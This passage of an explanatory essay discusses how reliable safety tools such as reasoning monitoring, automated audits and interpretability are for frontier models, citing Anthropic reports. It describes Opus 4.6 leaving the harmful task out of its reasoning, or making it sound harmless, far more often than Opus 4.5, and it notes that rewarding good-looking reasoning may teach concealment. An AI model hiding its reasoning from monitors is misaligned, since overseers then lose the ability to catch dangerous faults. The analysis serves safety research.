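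But this method could become less reliable as models improve. Opus 4.5 mentioned the harmful task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Opus 4.6 had become better at leaving things out or making them sound harmless. It didn't seem to be writing in a hidden code. When Anthropic trained one copy on its original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, the two did about equally well at maths, so the exact wording carried little of the useful information.

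Developers can also damage the method by accident. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to hide the rest. Anthropic (2025) said it was continuing to avoid training on the model's reasoning with Opus 4.5. But a technical error exposed a very small part of Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward, and Anthropic reported another incident that could have affected Mythos Preview. It also admitted that it had risked overestimating how far it could rely on monitoring a model's reasoning.

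Safety tools therefore don't mature together. Automated audits are getting stronger, written reasoning may be getting less informative, and interpretability is already useful for diagnosing faults but not yet reliable for detecting them. Progress in interpretability is a reasonable indicator of how well developers can find out what a model represents but doesn't write down, but it is a poor guide to how likely they are to catch a dangerous fault with any tool.

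A forecaster interested in safety tools as a whole could take all the serious faults a developer eventually found in a model and count how many it found before release, and by which method. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviours by monitoring what the model did. It found them after its own staff had started using an early version, but before any outside partner received the final model.
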